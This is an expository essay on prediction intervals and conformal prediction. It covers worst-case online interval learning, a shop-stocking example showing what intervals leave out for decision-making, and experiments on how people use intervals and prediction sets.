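When an online learning algorithm makes point predictions, always doing about as well as the best current predictor is enough to do well over the whole period, and its excess loss on arbitrary sequences is about as small as on random ones. But an interval learner that does well in the first half may cover points that it turns out not to need for its coverage target, and it can't get back the length it used to cover them.

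Knowing each day's distribution in advance wouldn't solve this either. In the earlier example, where 5% of cases are ten times as noisy as the rest, the ideal 90% intervals for each case have an average width of 4.77. If the cases arrive one a day, a fixed interval of ±1.88 also covers 90% of them, with a width of 3.76.

An interval learner has to trade length against misses. Srinivas's algorithm keeps an interval until its misses over the whole sequence, including the days before the algorithm adopted it, exceed αT. It then takes the shortest interval within that allowance and stretches it by a factor μ, which must be above 3. After an early period, each new interval is at least (μ − 1)/2 times as long as the last, so there can't be many replacements before an interval covers the whole range. Each interval adds at most about αT misses.

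With 10,000 days, a 1% target and a minimum length of 0.001, the benchmark misses at most 100 outcomes. By Srinivas's argument, the algorithm with μ = 5 could miss up to about 1,300. With μ = 101 it could miss up to about 480, but its intervals could be 101 times as long as the benchmark's. These figures are for the worst case, but Srinivas also proves that no algorithm can do substantially better on every sequence. No single algorithm can be the best for both arbitrary sequences and independent draws, because any algorithm that limits its length on all arbitrary sequences must miss several times as many outcomes as the target allows on some sequence of independent draws.

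Adaptive conformal inference guarantees long-run coverage on any sequence, so Srinivas's result implies that, in the worst case, it must use intervals far longer than the benchmark. This trade-off between coverage and length may partly explain the wide intervals it gave in the tests by Sun and colleagues, although real data streams are rarely as difficult as the worst case.

### When a point predictor is enough

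Most of these differences disappear when the noise has the same distribution for every input, and that distribution is symmetric with a single peak at zero. Le Bars and Humbert, citing earlier work by Jing Lei and colleagues, note that the mean is then the best centre at every coverage level. The best width is also the same for every input, and the shortest interval is also the equal-tailed one. The modeller needs only a good point predictor and the 1 − α quantile of the predictor's absolute errors on held-out data.

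The margin is easy to estimate. With normal noise, a 90% target and 1,000 calibration cases, its standard error is about 3% of the margin. Le Bars and Humbert show that the calibration step is also the right one for any fixed centre, because it estimates the smallest margin that reaches the target. Under these conditions, learning an interval is only slightly harder than learning a point, and their simulations with normal noise support this.

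Modellers can check the conditions by testing whether held-out errors are larger for some kinds of input than for others, and whether large errors fall equally often above and below the prediction. If the conditions fail, calibration still gives average coverage, but the intervals are wider than necessary. Compared with the narrowest intervals, centring on the mean adds 13% to the width in the exponential example, and using one width for everybody adds 23% in the two-group example. On real data a single width can add more, as it did in the tests by Romano and colleagues.

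## What an interval leaves out, and whether it helps people decide

A prediction interval can have exactly the right coverage and the smallest possible width and still leave out information someone needs to make a decision. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this objection to prediction sets, which are lists of possible answers that contain the right one a stated share of the time. A doctor given a set of three diagnoses can't tell from it how likely each one is, and the coverage guarantee provides no rule for choosing between them. Calibrated probabilities are easier to act on, because each person can weigh the same probabilities by how bad each mistake would be for them. The objection also applies to prediction intervals, which are sets of numbers.

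### A shop that orders for tomorrow

Suppose a shop loses 4 for every unit it is short and 1 for every unit left over. These costs are five times the pinball loss for the 80% quantile, so the shop's expected cost is lowest when it stocks the 80% quantile of demand. At that level, one more unit would save 4 on a fifth of days and waste 1 on the rest, so the average gain would be zero.

Now suppose a forecaster gives the shop only a 90% equal-tailed interval, from 60 to 140 units. Many patterns of demand have this interval. Demand might be normal with a mean of 100. It might be mostly low, with 75% of days between 60 and 80 and 15% between 80 and 140. Or it might form two clusters, with 45% of days between 60 and 70 and 45% between 130 and 140, as it could for a shop beside a stadium. (In the last two patterns, the other days are spread evenly over the ten units beyond each limit.)

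| Pattern of demand | Best stock | Expected cost at best stock | Expected cost at 120 | Expected cost at 140 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 34 | 34 | 43 |
| Mostly low | 80 | 40 | 50 | 62 |
| Two clusters | 137 | 40 | 60 | 41 |

The best stock level ranges from 80 to 137 depending on the pattern of demand, which the shop can't tell from the interval. If it assumes normal demand and orders 120, it pays 50% more than necessary when demand comes in two clusters.

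The shop could have asked for a 60% equal-tailed interval, whose upper limit is the 80% quantile it needs. But the forecaster has to know the shop's costs to choose that level. A neighbouring shop that loses 9 per missing unit needs the 90% quantile, which is the upper limit of an 80% interval. Neither shop needs the lower limit. With the whole distribution, each shop could read off its own quantile. The forecasting textbook chapter *Choice under uncertainty* likewise stresses that the type of forecast matters when a business wants to meet a target service level.

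### Large misses and separate regions

The interval also doesn't show the shop how far outside it demand may fall. When demand is normal, the busiest 5% of days exceed 140 by about 10 units on average. If those were festival days with a demand of 400 instead, the interval would still be 60 to 140 and the best stock would still be 120, but the expected cost would rise from 34 to 84. A shop that knew this might pay for an emergency supplier.

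In the two-cluster pattern, demand is never between 70 and 130, yet the interval's midpoint of 100 looks like a sensible forecast. A prediction set made of two pieces, 60 to 70 and 130 to 140, would also contain 90% of outcomes and would show the gap. The shop would then have a reason to find out whether there is a match tomorrow, because knowing which cluster to expect would cut its expected cost from 40 to about 6. Hullman and colleagues note that one benefit of showing uncertainty is that it can lead people to gather more evidence, and people can often tell from the shape of the uncertainty which evidence to look for.

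### Deciding by the worst plausible case

Some people would rather limit how badly things can go, leaving aside rare events, than minimize their average loss. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) prove in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that a well-chosen prediction set contains all the information these people need.

They measure an action by its value at risk, which at α = 0.1 is the highest level of utility that the action reaches at least 90% of the time. Their test on chest X-rays shows how this differs from an average. They score each action between 0 and 10. Doing nothing scores 10 for a healthy patient and 0 for one with COVID-19, while ordering more tests scores 4 and 8. If a patient has a 70% chance of being healthy and a 30% chance of having COVID-19, doing nothing scores 7 on average and testing scores 5.2, so someone who maximises the average does nothing.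 A risk-averse doctor instead uses the max-min rule, which chooses the action with the best worst case inside the prediction set. If the set contains both healthy and COVID-19, the worst case is 0 for doing nothing, 4 for testing and 2 for each of the other two actions (antibiotics and quarantine), so the doctor orders the tests.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that the max-min rule gives the best protection against the least favourable distribution consistent with the coverage guarantee. This holds when the decision-maker sees only the sets and knows only that their average coverage is 1 − α, with α below 0.5.

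Their other theorem shows that choosing the best policy and choosing the best prediction sets are the same problem. This is more surprising, because one would expect a set to discard information that a better policy could use. For each case, the best possible policy with full knowledge of the distribution chooses an action and a utility level, and the action reaches that level at least 90% of the time. In each case, the outcomes at which the chosen action would reach the level form a set. The true outcome is in this set exactly when the action reaches the level, so these are prediction sets with 90% coverage. The max-min rule applied to them gives levels at least as high as the original policy's. Conversely, if someone applies the max-min rule to any sets with 90% coverage, the utility reaches the level the rule gives at least 90% of the time.

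The shop can apply the rule to its interval of 60 to 140. If it stocks q, its worst cost within the interval is the larger of 4 × (140 − q) and q − 60. This is smallest when the two are equal, at q = 124, which is four fifths of the way up the interval and gives a worst cost of 64. For any interval, the worst cost under this rule is 0.8 times the width. A risk-averse shop that wants the lowest worst cost on average, at 90% average coverage, therefore wants the smallest average width at that coverage, which is also the goal of methods that learn intervals directly. No score can reward shortest intervals in general, but at least one kind of user has a good reason to want them.

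### What the result assumes

The theorem depends on the user's aim. Value at risk does not measure how bad the worst 10% of cases are, so the shop would make the same promise with or without festival days. Like average coverage, the promises also hold only on average over cases. Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough in practice. Hullman and colleagues accept the result but point out that the max-min strategy may not suit a particular use.

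The modeller must also know the user's utility function, because the best set depends on it. A set designed for one doctor's priorities can be poor for another's. The formula for the best sets uses the probability of each outcome given the input. Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm takes these probabilities from a model, then guarantees coverage using calibration data, which must be exchangeable with the new case. So the modeller needs an estimated distribution to build a good set, even if the user needs only the set itself.

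In the X-ray test, a computer applied each policy to images from four categories. The policy that maximised average utility resulted in no action for over 60% of the COVID-19 cases. The risk-averse policy, at α = 0.02, left under 10% of them without action, and its average utility was less than 5% lower. In a second test, on film recommendations, the risk-averse policy cut recommendations of films that the user rated 1 or 2 by 75%, but its average utility was 15% lower.

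A sceptic can reply that the scores were wrong. With the scores above, and only these two conditions possible, doing nothing scores better on average than testing when the patient is more than 57% likely to be healthy. If leaving COVID-19 untreated scored −50 instead of 0, that threshold would rise to 91%. A doctor horrified by the 60% figure may value the outcomes differently from the table, and could change the scores and still decide by averages. This reply is a good one when people can put a number on how bad a disaster would be, but many can't, and a cap on how often things go badly may be easier for them to state.

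### Ranges that are narrow and wrong

Another defence of intervals is that anyone can check them by counting how often they contain the true value, and can understand "between 60 and 140" without knowing about probability distributions. But people may not judge a range by whether it contains the answer. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Yaniv and Foster asked participants to rank estimates by preference. Their 1997 paper, *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, describes a question about how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987. Participants knew that the answer was 159, and about 90% preferred "140–150" to "50–300", although only the wider range contained the answer.

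They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. People judge an error relative to the precision of the estimate, and also want estimates precise enough to use.

The preference for the narrow range is more reasonable than it sounds. Its midpoint is 14 away from the answer, while the wide range's midpoint is 16 away. If both had been 90% intervals, the interval score, where lower is better, would have been 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 for the narrow range and 250 for the wide one, in line with the participants' preference. At 95%, the scores would have been 370 and 250, favoring the wide range. The study is better evidence that people value precision than that they are indifferent to coverage.

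The 1997 paper also reports a study in which 43 students gave 95% intervals for 42 general-knowledge questions. The intervals contained the truth 43% of the time, and the median student would have had to make them 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Someone used to such narrow ranges could easily mistake the width of a calibrated interval for a sign that the forecaster is ignorant.

### Trials with numerical intervals

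The experiment closest to the shop's problem is in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* (Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson, 2010). Participants set the next week's production level when underproduction cost twice as much per unit as overproduction, or the reverse. They received a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. The intervals did not improve decisions, and they made people respond less to the difference in costs. Goodwin and colleagues propose a rule of thumb and calculate that decisions would be nearly optimal if people applied it to 85% intervals. Dividing an 85% interval in proportion to the costs, as the risk-averse shop does, also works well. If demand is normal and underproduction costs twice as much, going two thirds of the way up the interval gives the 68% quantile, close to the ideal 67%.

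The failure doesn't prove that the participants needed a distribution. *Decision bias in the newsvendor problem with a known demand distribution* (2000) reports experiments on the same kind of stocking decision in which people's orders were biased even though they knew the whole distribution. Both results suggest that people need help turning uncertainty into an order, whatever form the forecast takes. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal found in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* that production decisions moved further from the optimum when people also received scenarios for the coming period.

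The largest body of evidence concerns whether people follow a forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 preregistered studies with 17,615 participants, who earned bonuses for accurate predictions, mostly of sports results. Participants made a prediction, saw a forecast (usually from a statistical model) and chose which to submit. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 total points. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. Gaertig and Simmons call these ranges confidence intervals, but they are prediction intervals.

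In the ten sports studies, people were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the forecast when it came with an interval. The interval increased their use of the forecast in nine of the ten studies, and the effect was statistically significant in five. Following the well-made forecasts was usually wise, since they beat the participants' own guesses on average. But the effect was no smaller when the forecasts were deliberately bad, so the intervals made advice more persuasive without helping people tell good advice from bad. Within a study, the intervals could hardly have helped with this, because every game had the same margin, such as plus or minus 15 points.

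*Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025) varied the width of the intervals. In its first experiment, 80 participants each estimated the prices of 12 houses, saw an interval from a simulated AI system, and could then revise their estimates. Participants whose first guess lay outside a very narrow interval moved about 88% of the way to its midpoint. They moved less when the interval was wider, which was the right response because Holstein and colleagues had placed the midpoints of wider intervals further from the true price.

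Participants whose guess was already inside the interval changed their answer much less, and for them the width made little difference. They seem to have used the interval to check their own answer. This is reasonable when the interval is narrow, but a wide interval also contains many poor guesses. Every participant saw intervals, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better or worse with a single number.

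### Trials with sets of labels

In other trials, people saw sets of labels, such as the possible names of an object in a picture. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered randomised trial in which people were more accurate with conformal sets, which are larger when the model is less certain, than with fixed-size sets with the same coverage. *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023) used 715 questionnaires about images and found that people picked the right label more often when the sets were smaller.

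These results are weaker evidence about intervals. A set of labels narrows the answer to a short list, and a person looking at the picture can often recognise the right label on it, whereas nobody can recognise tomorrow's demand among the numbers from 60 to 140. The advantage of varying set sizes is the finding most likely to carry over to intervals. It suggests that people can use the size of a set as a sign of difficulty.

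Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) ran two online experiments for *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*. People made better decisions when they saw the AI system's uncertainty for each case than when they saw only its predictions, and the second experiment found benefits across several ways of presenting the probabilities. These results support showing uncertainty in general, but they don't show that ranges are the best format. Ranges may also be hard to read. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) lists prediction intervals, along with variances and probabilities, as complex for end users. Researchers misread them too. Hullman and colleagues cite applied papers that describe conformal sets as giving "personalized" uncertainty, although the guarantee holds only on average.
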